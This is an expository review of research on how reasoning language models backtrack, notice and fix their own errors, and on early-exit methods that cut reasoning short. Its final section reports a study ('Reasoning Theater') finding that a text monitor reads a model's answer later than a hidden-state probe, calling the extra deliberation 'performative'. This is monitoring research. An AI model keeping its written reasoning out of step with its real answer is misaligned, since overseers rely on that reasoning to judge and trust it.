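The models in these tests looked for an error because they were asked to. Reasoning models, which developers train to write long solutions before answering, also backtrack unprompted, often starting with "Wait". The word could mark when the model registers a problem, come later, or be a habit of style. The model's internal state just before the word already makes it probable, so the open questions are how much earlier the first sign appears and whether that sign is related to an error.

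Sometimes the text shows doubt before the model writes "Wait". *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) gives an example from Qwen3-8B. The model's solution required a number to be divisible by 17. It found that the number was not, and wrote that the equation had no solution, with a question mark. On the next line, it wrote that this contradicted a theorem. It then wrote, "Wait, wait, maybe my error is in the initial steps." Its final answer was still wrong, at 134 instead of 110.

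### The state just before "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small reasoning model built on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a crosscoder, a network that breaks the hidden states of two related models into a common list of features, here 32,768 of them. They then estimated how much each feature contributes to the probability of "wait":

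contribution of feature j = M − M(with feature j set to zero)

M is the total probability of all spellings of "wait" in the state just before the word. If M is 0.60 with the feature and 0.52 without it, the feature's contribution is 0.08. The researchers averaged these estimates over 620 solutions cut off just before the first "wait", and kept the 50 features that raised its probability most and the 50 that lowered it most.

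The features that raised the probability of "Wait" were mostly active in passages where the model backtracked or checked its work. Many that lowered it were active where the model restarted or finished its reasoning. The researchers then strengthened or weakened each feature while the model worked on one problem, finding three primes that add up to 100. Strengthening the features that raised the probability often produced nothing but "wait wait wait", and weakening them removed the word. The researchers suspect that these features simply promote the token. Some of the other features changed the reasoning. With one, the model went back to its initial approach, and with another it kept repeating that it did not know.

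They also strengthened four features, one at a time, during the first 100 tokens of solutions to 100 maths problems. The model had originally solved 81. With the three features that lower the probability of "wait", it solved 84, 81 and 79, differences that could easily be chance. With the fourth, which raises that probability, it solved 61, and its solutions became 45% longer. So the state before "wait" can influence the reasoning that follows, but making the word more likely does not necessarily lead to better corrections. The experiment also did not separate cases where the model had made an error from cases where it had not.

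### A signal from the sentence before

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a useful signal earlier in the text, using the same model. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, they had GPT-4o mark the backtracks in 300 solutions. They averaged the hidden states at a fixed distance before the backtracks and subtracted the average over all solutions. Adding the difference, v, to the hidden states during generation made the model write "wait" and "hmm" more often. The effect was strongest when v came from states 8 to 13 tokens before the backtrack, usually around the start of the preceding sentence. This suggests that something relevant to backtracking is present about a sentence before the model backtracks. Because v is an average over many solutions, it does not show when doubt arose in any particular one.

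The researchers also ran the same solutions through the base model, Llama 3.1 8B, which had no reasoning training. A direction computed from its states closely resembled the reasoning model's direction (cosine similarity 0.74) and was about as effective at inducing backtracking in that model. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. Reasoning training therefore seems to have taught the model to use an existing representation for backtracking.

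The meaning of that representation is unknown. The base model's direction does not directly raise the probability of "wait" or "but", so it probably represents something more abstract than either word. It is a poor detector of backtracking, because it is active through much of the text and some backtracks occur without it. Adding random noise to the hidden states also produced more "Wait"s, though far fewer than the direction did. Some backtracks may therefore be a response to disturbed computation, even when the written solution contains no mistake.

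### Whether the approach seems to be working

*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) looked for a representation of how likely the current approach is to succeed. The researchers ran Qwen3-8B on 300 conversations, written by Claude Opus 4.6, in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. In paragraphs written after the player had discovered the rule, they separately averaged the hidden states before and after the point where the text satisfied it. The difference between the two averages gave them a "value" direction.

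On competition maths problems, the model's position along this direction dropped sharply just before it backtracked. Pushing the hidden states towards high value made backtracking less common, and pushing them towards low value made it more common. These results are the best evidence that an internal change precedes "Wait" and helps to cause it.

The change does not necessarily mean that the model has detected an error. Jiang and colleagues compared correct programs with altered versions of them. The value was lower for the altered versions, but it fell more when variables were renamed to single letters than when real bugs were introduced. Renaming variables does not make a program wrong, so the value partly reflects how unusual the code looks. The value of an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", also rose after the researchers trained models to prefer it. When told to use that word in their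 code, the models explained the code less, as they did when pushed towards high value.

### A habit that a thousand examples can teach

If "Wait" were only a matter of style, a model could learn it from a few examples without becoming better at correcting itself. *Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) compared two models built on Qwen2.5-32B. R1-32B was trained on about 800,000 examples, and s1.1-32B on about 1,000 solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

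The researchers stopped each solution at successive points, asked the model for an answer, and measured the probability of the correct one, which often rose suddenly. They called a "Wait" before the largest rise a "rethink" and one after it a "recall". At a recall, the model is typically double-checking an answer it has already reached. The labels depend only on whether the "Wait" comes before or after the largest rise, so a "rethink" did not necessarily cause the rise.

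s1.1-32B, the model with less training, wrote about 1.5 times as many "rethink" waits as R1-32B, but R1-32B's were about four times as likely to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points. Blocking "Wait", "But", "Alternatively" and other tokens associated with wrong answers lowered R1-32B's accuracy from 81.0% to 77.3%, whereas a similar block raised s1.1-32B's from 70.2% to 71.2%. Training on a thousand examples apparently taught s1.1-32B to write "Wait" but not to use it as effectively as R1-32B. R1-32B's drop in accuracy was modest, though a model that cannot write "Wait" may still change course in other words.

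### Going back far enough

A backtrack repairs an error only if the model returns to the step where it went wrong. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026), in *When Does In-Context Search Help?*, measured how closely a model can identify that step. They inserted one wrong calculation into chains of arithmetic and solutions of equations, continued correctly from the wrong result, and asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct for the earliest error. The reflection delay is

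delay = r − k

where k is the first wrong step and r is the step that the model names. If the error is in step 3 and the model names step 5, the delay is 2. In both tasks a substantial share of the answers had a delay of zero, with a thin tail of later steps. The paper shows this distribution without giving an average. The delay measures how accurately the model points when asked, so it is not the time between an error and a spontaneous "Wait".

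Wolf and colleagues also calculated how delays in flagging errors would slow an idealised search. Each time the model flags a step as wrong, that step becomes less likely in later attempts, by a factor of e^(−η) relative to the alternatives, but the steps before it are unaffected. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, each wrong path can continue in at least two ways, and the model flags only errors in the second half. Its chance of choosing the right first step can then stay the same for 2^(20/2) = 1,024 attempts.

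Shorter delays are costly as well. If there are W options at each step and delays of up to Δ steps, the paper's upper bound on the number of attempts grows by roughly this factor:

1 + W + W² + … + W^Δ

With three options, the factor is 13 for a delay of two steps and 121 for a delay of four. Real models don't have to follow this rule, but some do keep returning to paths they have already rejected. The researchers found such loops in 48% of the failed solutions sampled from a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 28% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model, on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

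### Early repairs and late bursts

Repeated backtracking is also more common in wrong solutions. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi collected 6,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. They used the same model, with its reasoning mode off, to score every line for how strongly it reconsidered earlier work. They defined a burst as two or more backtracks, each starting within 500 words of the one before. The results below are for the 2024 problems and count only backtracks that scored at least 50 or 60.

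| | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions with at least one backtrack | 77–80% | 98–99% |
| Median position of the first backtrack | about 2,500 words | about 3,500 words |
| Bursts per solution | 1.2 | 3.9–4.0 |
| Share of backtracks that fall in bursts | 47–50% | 79–80% |
| Chance that a line in the last twentieth is a backtrack | 1.6–1.7% | 9.5–9.9% |

When correct solutions contained a backtrack, it usually came earlier than in wrong solutions, so an early backtrack is not a sign of failure. Wrong solutions differ in that their backtracks recur and continue to the end.

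Some of this difference is probably due to problem difficulty, because the averages mix easy and hard problems. The last twentieth of a correct solution may also mostly write up an answer the model has already accepted. Late bursts are therefore better evidence that the model has not settled on an approach than that it keeps finding new errors.

### Most reflections confirm the answer

Models often continue reasoning after they have reached an answer. Kang, Deng and colleagues counted how often this changes the answer in *First Try Matters* (2025). They collected 3,427 maths solutions from each of eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters, and used another model to find every point where a solution reached a candidate answer. They called the text between one candidate and the next a reflection.

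Over 90% of reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% replaced a wrong answer with a right one. The text after the first candidate answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

These figures may understate how useful reflection is. Most reflections have nothing to correct because the first answer was already right. If a model's first answers are right 80% of the time and its final answers 83%, reflection has fixed a net 15% of the wrong ones. The count also starts at the first candidate answer, so it leaves out any backtracking that kept a wrong answer from being written.

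Kang and colleagues also tested what models learn from such text. They trained two ordinary models on solutions that stopped at the first candidate answer or continued to the sixth, with the same total number of tokens. The longer solutions raised accuracy by about four points, but nearly all the gain came from better first answers. Training on text full of reflections can therefore raise accuracy without making the model much better at correcting itself.

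d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, counted changes of strategy instead of changes of answer. Among more than a million solutions, 6.3% contained one, and those solutions were usually less accurate than the rest. But the models had at most 8 billion parameters and only brief reasoning training, which raised the main model's maths accuracy from 31% to 35%. The result may not apply to stronger reasoning models.

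### Changing an answer without words

Some models can change their preferred answer before they write anything. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that runs the same block of layers repeatedly. They ran the block 30 times and read the answer probabilities after each pass. When asked how to classify starfish, the model first favoured "fish" and later switched to "echinoderm".

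The researchers counted a backtrack when one option led for at least three passes and another then led for at least three and became the final answer. Backtracks occurred in 32% of instances on a set of 260 multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 34% higher in those instances than in the others. The final answer after a backtrack was right 52% of the time, so if the 34% is a relative difference, accuracy without a backtrack was about 39%.

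This correlation does not show that switching improved the answers. Cui and Ye did not test what happens when the model is prevented from switching, and it may have switched on questions it was more likely to get right anyway. In their breakdown, all the abandoned answers were wrong, and 52% of switches ended on the right one. That is well above the one-third expected from choosing randomly among the other three options, but far from reliable correction.

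A switch also doesn't require the model to detect an error. The model had not yet written "fish", and its early preference for that answer may just have been an unfinished calculation. In 72% of switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, which is consistent with a slower association replacing a quick one.

### What a written backtrack is evidence of

When a model writes "Wait" or "mistake", it usually goes on to reconsider something. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports a manual check of 100 passages found by searching for such words, and 94 of them contained real self-correction or recalculation. But recalculation may only confirm what the model had already written.

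Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, separated revising a step from merely expressing doubt. For each behaviour they calculated

lift = P(right answer | behaviour present) − P(right answer | behaviour absent)

One study sampled eight solutions to each of 250 maths problems from a small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, and compared solutions to the same problem. Self-correction had a lift of 27 percentage points, while expressing uncertainty had a lift of less than one. In a larger set of 15 models, self-correction had its largest lift, 39 points, when the solution contained a detectable failure.

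Those figures may be too high, because GPT-4o was given the correct answer before it labelled the behaviours and could have recognised a correction more readily when it succeeded. The lift also shrank as models grew, from 30 points at 2 billion parameters to 6 at 32 billion in one family of vision-language models. So for frontier models, a written correction may be weak evidence about whether the final answer is right.

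A single "Wait" is even weaker evidence. Wolf and colleagues estimated a small model's chance of success at each "Wait" in solutions that ended correctly. Most changes from one "Wait" to the next were small, some were negative, and a few were large gains. A written backtrack is therefore reasonable evidence that the model's confidence in its approach has fallen, probably before the word appears. A reader has to check what the model revises to learn whether it has found a real error.

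## Why a noticed error often stays uncorrected

To correct its own error, a model has to notice it, decide to revise, and have a better answer. The chance of a correction is then a product of three probabilities:

P(corrected) = P(notices) × P(revises | notices) × P(new answer is right | revises)

Figures from Kumaran and colleagues suggest that Gemma corrected about 10% of its wrong trivia answers. It noticed about 31% of the errors, decided to correct 97% of those, and had a better answer for 33% of the ones it tried to correct. It almost always decided to try because the prompt invited a second attempt, so nearly all the uncorrected errors were ones it didn't notice or had no better answer for. A model that is simply answering a user isn't invited to try again.

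Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that language models could not reliably correct their own reasoning without outside feedback. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) measured detection and correction separately on school maths problems. GPT-3.5 Turbo recognised 81.5% of its wrong solutions when asked about them, but fixed only 26.8% when asked to check and correct them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10.1% and fixed 29.1%. It must have fixed many errors that it did not report, probably by solving the problem again, so correction does not strictly depend on detection.

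Both models are old, and Li requested corrections only for wrong solutions, so the results leave out any right answers the same request would have spoiled. Li also concludes that more accurate models make errors that are harder to fix, but the most accurate model, DeepSeek-Chat, made only 30 errors and fixed five. The confidence interval for that rate, 6% to 35%, includes the rates of the other two models.

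A model can have the better answer and still fail to write it. This happened in a case of answer thrashing, when Claude worked out 24 but kept writing 48.

### Right when asked, silent while writing

A model may leave a wrong answer uncorrected even when it has the knowledge to reject it. In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to name, for example, a politician born in New York City. They kept a wrong answer, such as Hillary Clinton, only if the model gave facts that ruled it out in a separate conversation. When the models continued writing after these wrong answers, they took back between 1.5% and 26% of them, depending on the model and the set of questions.

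A model that leaves an error uncorrected may have registered it without mentioning it, or may not have registered it at that moment. To find out which, Yang and Jia trained a probe on true and false answers to unrelated questions and applied it to the model's state after its own answer. The probe was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, but much better at predicting which answers the model would take back. They conclude that the model usually stays silent because its state at that moment represents the wrong answer as right. When they pushed the state at the answer's last token towards "wrong", the models took back over 70% of all answers, including right ones, and pushing it towards "right" brought retractions close to zero.

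Part of this effect came from making the model continue after its answer, which gave it a chance to reconsider. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B normally ended its response straight after the answer in 74% of cases, but in only 0.2% after the push towards "wrong". Continuing is not enough by itself, though. Qwen2.5 7B almost never stopped straight after its answer, and it still took back only 11% of its wrong answers.

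Goel and colleagues' models also did not mention the errors, but in that study the probes did detect them. The researchers had planted those errors, whereas Yang and Jia's models had generated their answers themselves. A model that doesn't mention a planted error may therefore have registered it without acting on it, but if the error is the model's own, it more likely went unregistered.

*RiddleBench* (2025) reports that QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, flagged its own flawed reasoning 17.3% of the time and another model's 44.1%. The paper interprets the gap as a bias towards confirming the model's own work. But, as with Gemma's trivia answers, the model's own errors come only from questions it got wrong. A fair comparison would present the same errors both as the model's own and as another model's.

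### The same error in two roles

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same errors either in the model's own response or in the user's message. One error was giving 3 as the answer to 1 + 1. The model ended its turn without correcting this error when it was in its own response, but replied that the answer was 2 when it was in the user's message. Other test items contained errors in multi-step maths solutions.

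Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − A(own) / A(user)

Here A(own) is the share of correct final answers when the error is in the model's response, and A(user) is the share when it is in the user's message. If A(own) were 28% and A(user) were 80%, the blind spot would be 65%. Across 14 open-weight models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. It brought most of these models close to the accuracy of their reasoning counterparts:

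| Model | Right answers after an error in its own response | With "Wait" added | Reasoning counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57% | 90% | 91% |
| Phi-4 | 33% | 70% | 71% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12% | 87% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5% | 79% | 89% |

For the two Qwen models, the counterpart is the same model with its reasoning mode switched on. These models could fix most of the planted errors. Tsui measured only the final answers, so it is less clear whether the models failed to notice the errors or noticed them and did nothing. The format of the test could also explain part of the gap, because a user's message calls for a reply, while a finished answer in the model's own turn is a natural place to stop. Tsui notes that the design cannot separate the effect of who wrote the error from the effect of where it appears in the conversation.

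Tsui got Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to correct more of their "own" errors by shifting their hidden states towards the user's role, along the average difference between the hidden states for the two roles. Shifting them in a random direction generally had no such effect. At the strongest setting, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new reply before it made the correction, as if the earlier text had come from the user. Adding "Wait" hardly moved the hidden states in this direction, so there are at least two ways to trigger a correction.

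The blind spot probably comes from training. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in common training sets for models without reasoning. The typical example contained none, compared with 30 and 170 per example in two large sets written by reasoning models. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two sets reduced its blind spot by 76%. Most of the test problems were about maths, but over 98% of the training examples were not, so the model had probably learned to reconsider rather than to calculate better.

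Reasoning models had small blind spots, and some did slightly better when the error was in their own response. One exception was an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had a blind spot of 49% on the easiest questions. Among closed models, Tsui measured blind spots of 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Both are now much less capable than the best models. The test requires writing the start of a model's reply, which most providers do not let outsiders do.

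In a related experiment with a newer model, Song (2026, *Cross-Context Review*) had Claude Opus 4.6 review 30 pieces of code and text, each with five planted errors. The model missed most of the errors in every condition. It found 28% when it reviewed the work in the session that had produced it, 27% in a fresh session, and 23% on a second review in the original session, which also raised more false alarms. The fresh session was better than the repeated review, but Song could not establish that it was better than a single review in the original session.

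### Planted errors make correction look easier

The 64.5% figure does not estimate how often models leave their own mistakes uncorrected. Tsui also took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them to the user's message. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They clearly had the knowledge to correct the errors they caught and had not used it, but they may not have been able to recognise or fix the rest.

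Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found a similar difference between planted and natural errors. They inserted a false sum such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning of three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On school maths problems, the models corrected their written reasoning in fewer than 6% of cases, but in 55% to 78% they gave the right final answer after their reasoning had ended in a wrong one. Qwen3-4B corrected its written reasoning more often, in 42.7% of cases on these problems and 81.9% on harder ones.

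When the model's reasoning went wrong without a planted error, it rarely recovered to give a correct final answer. The paper reports a recovery rate of at most 1.9%, but this is a share of all solutions, including those with correct reasoning. Its figures imply a recovery rate of about 5% to 11% among solutions with wrong reasoning on school maths. That is still far lower than the rate for planted errors, probably because errors are usually planted in problems that the model can solve.

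Phan and colleagues also computed a direction from the hidden states of solutions that had silently recovered from errors. Adding this direction made the models better at identifying mistakes and, with extra reasoning time, at solving problems. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, failed to repair answers with steering and patching.

### Inserting a doubt

If a model can correct some errors when simply prompted to reconsider, the timing of that prompt should matter. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) took failed maths solutions from Qwen3-8B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base, which have no reasoning training. They cut each solution at 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% of its length and let the model continue, either directly or after a short doubt such as "Wait, is that correct?" The doubt never pointed to a particular mistake.

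With a doubt, around 15% of the failed solutions reached the right answer. The paper's plot shows that recovery rates fell as the cut moved later, both with and without the doubt. Without it, recovery was close to zero at the 90% cut, and the gap between the two conditions was larger for later cuts.

An early cut helps partly because it may come before the error. If the model goes wrong 30% of the way through, a cut at 20% removes the mistake, and a fresh continuation may avoid it by chance. A cut at 90% leaves in the mistake and everything derived from it. The model can then recover only by rejecting its own work, which it rarely does unprompted.

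The 15% recovery rate may overstate how often the model recovers. The model continued four times from each cut, and if one right answer in four counted as a recovery, a single attempt succeeded only about 4% of the time. The experiment also used only failed solutions, so it does not show how many right answers the same doubt would have led the model to replace with wrong ones.

Other results suggest that acting on a suspected error can do considerable harm. Kim and colleagues looked at doubts that reasoning models expressed when no error was visible in the text. GPT-5 judged that the solution was on a wrong path in only 24.4% of these cases. The share is low partly because the models were usually on a right path. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, asking five non-reasoning models to correct themselves improved 233 answers and made 342 worse. For 69.6% of the answers that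 got worse, the main cause was that the model had identified a problem that did not exist.

Inserting the doubt only when token entropy is high may miss errors, because Kim and colleagues found that entropy fell at similar rates over the course of right and wrong solutions. Entropy measures uncertainty about the next token, not about the final answer, so it can stay low after a wrong equation if each line of algebra that follows is easy to predict. These results are averages for two models on one competition, so they do not rule out a brief spike at the error, such as the one Zhu and colleagues observed. They do suggest that a model can become steadily more confident while working towards a wrong answer.

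The paper also argues mathematically that occasional doubts are enough to bring a model back. If H₀ is the initial uncertainty about the answer, η the target, ρ the chance of a doubt at each step and δ the least amount by which a doubt reduces uncertainty, then

expected number of steps ≤ (H₀ − η) / (ρδ)

With H₀ = 2 nats, η = 0.2, ρ = 0.05 and δ = 0.3, the limit is 120 steps. But the proof assumes that every doubt is informative, which is the point in question. Low uncertainty also means only that the model has settled on an answer, which may be wrong.

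### Trying again without a better idea

A model can notice that its approach has failed, write that it will try another, and still make no progress. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, Qwen3-8B-Base had to find the smallest sphere that could hold any box with a surface area of 54 and a volume of 23. It assumed that all sides were equal, found that this gave a volume of 27, and wrote that this was not possible. At step 245, it was still repeating the same identity and writing that it needed "another approach". After fine-tuning on 800 solutions full of expressed doubt, the model solved the problem. Because so few examples can teach little mathematics, the original model probably failed more from lacking the habit of searching than from lacking knowledge.

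In a 2024 experiment, Ye and colleagues tested the effect of making a model try again. They used the same kind of synthetic maths problems as in their work on early forecasts, where the typical error is to start calculating a quantity whose inputs are still missing. In about 60% of these cases, a probe could detect right after the model had written the quantity's name that it was not ready to be calculated, but the model calculated it anyway.

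The researchers suggest that the model registers the error more easily after naming the quantity, because it can then focus on that one instead of considering every quantity it could calculate next. But its training data contained only correct solutions, none of which took back a step.

First, whenever the probe detected an error, they returned the model to the end of the previous sentence and sampled again, up to ten times per solution. Then they trained new models from scratch on solutions with written retractions. Each step in these solutions had a fixed chance of naming a wrong quantity, followed by a marker for going back and another attempt. The results below are for problems that needed 23 operations, while the training problems needed at most 15.

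| Training data and method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 78% |
| Correct solutions only, with retries when the probe raises an alarm | 80% |
| Retractions, 5% chance per step | 84% |
| Retractions, 20% chance per step | 92% |
| Retractions, 50% chance per step | 94% |

The last figure rose to 95% when the training did not reward the model for predicting the wrong names. All models trained on the same amount of text, so those with more retractions trained on fewer problems. The models also did not simply copy the errors. A model trained with a 20% chance of a retraction at each step averaged fewer than 0.3 retractions per problem.

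Ye and colleagues conclude that correcting an error is a different skill from drawing another random sample. The small gain from retries only partly supports this, because the probe missed about 40% of the actual mistakes, even though it was 99% accurate across all quantities. Retries helped considerably more with a perfect detector, so undetected errors were still part of the problem.

The model trained on correct solutions did not learn to correct itself when the researchers fine-tuned it with LoRA, a method that adjusts only a small number of added weights. The same method worked when Tsui used it on Llama 3.1 8B. Light fine-tuning may be able to bring out a skill that a model picked up in earlier training but not create a new one. Llama's original training text probably included people correcting themselves, and Ward and colleagues found that reasoning training reuses a direction already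 present in that model.

### The surrounding text supports the error

Text already in a model's context can lead it back to its mistake. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted wrong solutions into the reasoning of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Adding "But wait, let me think again" greatly improved accuracy, but the models still did far worse than when they solved the problems from scratch. Larger models did not always recover better. They were more likely than smaller ones to continue with a short inserted passage about an unrelated question.

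An ordinary language model cannot erase what it has written, so a wrong step stays in its context even after the model retracts it. A masked diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks, fills them in over many steps and in any order, and can blank out a position to fill it again. If the inability to erase were the main reason errors stay uncorrected, masked diffusion models should correct theirs easily.

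*Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model on 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles, where each cell has one correct digit. A probe distinguished wrong cells from right ones in the final grid with an AUROC of 0.838, compared with 0.685 for the model's confidence. At the step that first filled a cell, while the cell was still blank, the probe reached 0.866, so the error was already detectable as the model committed to it.

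The researchers then blanked out one wrong cell and left everything else in place. The model gave the same wrong digit an average probability of 0.869. To see why, suppose a row should read 1, 2, 3, 4 and the model has written 1, 2, 4, 3. If the third cell is blank, the only missing digit is 4, so the model restores its error.

Reopening all the wrong cells at once avoids this trap, but it repaired only 6 of 77 failed puzzles, because the model's written reasoning still supported the wrong digits. Reopening the reasoning written after the first error raised the number to 13, or to 15 when the researchers used the known solution to choose the best amount to reopen for each puzzle. In the other 62 puzzles, the model failed to find the correct solution even when the researchers identified the errors and decided what to reopen.

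Oh and colleagues had more success when they replaced whole passages. Their method, DiVR, uses a verifier trained to predict the final outcome. The verifier scores the text after every block of 32 tokens, and if the score is low, the model writes four alternatives to the block and the method keeps the version with the best score. On school maths problems, this raised the accuracy of a fine-tuned model from 68.7% to 78.8% with about twice the computation. It fixed 154 of 413 wrong answers and, judging by the totals, made about 21 right answers wrong. Using the same verifier to choose among four complete solutions raised accuracy further, to 82.2%, but took four times as much computation as a single solution.

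In 114 of the 154 repairs, the first replacement came in the opening block, before the model had written much that could support a mistake.

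## Early exit: a settled answer is not a correct answer

Reasoning models often keep writing after they have reached an answer, and Kang and colleagues found that most of this extra text only confirms it. Early exit saves computation by ending the reasoning once a signal indicates that the answer is settled. This can preserve the model's accuracy even if the signal carries no information about whether the answer is right.

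### How a method decides to stop

*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) describes the procedure that these methods share. At certain checkpoints, the method measures something about the reasoning so far. If the measurement passes a threshold, the method inserts the marker that ends the model's thinking, and the model has to answer from what it has already written. The methods differ mainly in what they measure.

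Some early-exit methods ask the model for a trial answer at regular intervals and stop when several in a row agree. DEER, a method from 2025, asks for a trial answer only at words such as "Wait", and stops if the model gave the answer's tokens a high enough probability. Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers, so for them DEER also requires the model to end its thinking by itself after the trial answer. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (Xiang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested the two conditions separately, and stopping on confidence alone gave the lower accuracy.

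DTSR, an early-exit method, gives the same model the question and the reasoning so far in a separate prompt, and asks it to score from 0 to 100 whether the reasoning is sufficient. It runs this check at words like "Wait", at least 64 tokens apart, and the reasoning stops only at a score of 100. On three Qwen3 models, DTSR shortened the output by 29% to 35%, while average accuracy changed by between −0.9 and +0.4 percentage points. Asking for the score in the middle of the model's own reasoning worked less well, which fits Tsui's finding that models correct an error more readily when it is outside their own response.

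Other methods read hidden states. Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) developed one called TERMINATOR. They used a language model to find where in each finished solution the reasoning model first reached its final answer, right or wrong. They then trained a probe, built from a copy of the reasoning model's last layer, to predict at every token whether that point had passed. TERMINATOR ends the reasoning when most of the last ten predictions are positive. It shortened reasoning by 14% to 55% on average across benchmarks in maths, science and coding.

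The probe predicts something that only the finished solution can confirm. As with fatal steps, even a probe that used all the information in the hidden states would therefore sometimes be wrong.

Nguyen and colleagues compared ten early-exit methods on five models and eight benchmarks, and no method was consistently best. Some models continued to reason in the answer after an early-exit method had ended their thinking.

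### Entropy after a forced end of thinking

Wang, McInerney and colleagues (2025), in *EAT*, use a signal that doesn't require a full trial answer. EAT stands for "entropy after" the end-of-thinking marker. The method works as follows:

1. The model writes one more line of reasoning, line n.
2. The method temporarily adds the end-of-thinking marker, usually followed by "Final answer:", and computes the entropy E_n of the next token.
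3. It updates a running mean M and a running variance V, which give recent lines more weight.
4. It divides V_n by 1 − (1 − α)^n, because both running values started at zero and are too low at first.
5. If the result is below a threshold δ, the model answers. Otherwise the method removes the marker and the model writes another line, up to a token limit.

The updates in step 3 are

M_n = (1 − α)M_{n−1} + αE_n

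V_n = (1 − α)V_{n−1} + α(E_n − M_n)²

where α sets how quickly old lines lose weight. Suppose α is 0.2, and late in a solution the running mean is 1.0 nats and the variance 0.10. On the next line, the entropy drops to 0.5 nats. The mean falls to 0.9 and the variance rises to 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.9)² = 0.112, so the model continues. If the entropy then stays at 0.5, the variance drops below a threshold of 0.001 on the 26th line at that level.

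The rule tests whether the entropy has stopped changing, not whether it is low, so the method can stop while the model is still quite uncertain. An entropy of 0.5 nats, for example, corresponds to probabilities of 80% and 20% for two possible first tokens.

EAT used 12% to 22% fewer tokens on two maths benchmarks without lowering accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Wang and colleagues reported results only for questions on which the model's success rate eventually exceeded 80%. On many of the others, the entropy never settled and EAT used its whole token budget. Because of this selection, the GPQA result provides little evidence about cases where the model settles on a wrong answer.

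The signal can also come from a different model than the one reasoning. A 4-billion-parameter model could supply the entropy by reading the text of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning, so much of the information needed to decide when to stop is in the text.

### Reading the answer before the text states it

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked how far in advance a probe can read the answer a model's text will state. They tested DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS, with 120 billion, both much larger than most models studied in this field. The multiple-choice questions came from GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Redux, an easier set that mostly tests recall.

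The researchers cut each chain of reasoning at successive points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. First, a probe read the hidden states of all the tokens up to the cut and learned which ones to give more weight. They chose this design because a linear probe on a single token did little better than chance. Second, in forced answering, the model had to choose an option immediately. Third, a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text and named the answer the model had indicated, or replied "N/A" if there was none yet.

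On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor caught up later. On GPQA, all three started near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured how differently the probe's and the monitor's accuracy grew as the reasoning went on. A value near zero means they improved together.

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
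| GPT-OSS | 0.435 | 0.227 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is therefore very clear for DeepSeek-R1 but weaker for GPT-OSS. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in writing although its answer is already readable. Performative reasoning may not explain the whole gap between the probe and the monitor, because the "N/A" option discouraged the monitor from working out the answer itself. On an easy question, the probe could have an advantage even if any competent reader could guess the model's choice.

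The probe can also end the reasoning early. For DeepSeek-R1, stopping when the probe reached 95% confidence on MMLU-Redux saved 68% of the tokens, and stopping at 80% confidence on GPQA saved 50%. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy, so a model that normally scored 80% would score about 78%. The paper's abstract reports savings of up to 80% and 30%, respectively, "with similar accuracy". The probe itself supplied the answer in these tests, which was possible only because each question had four options.

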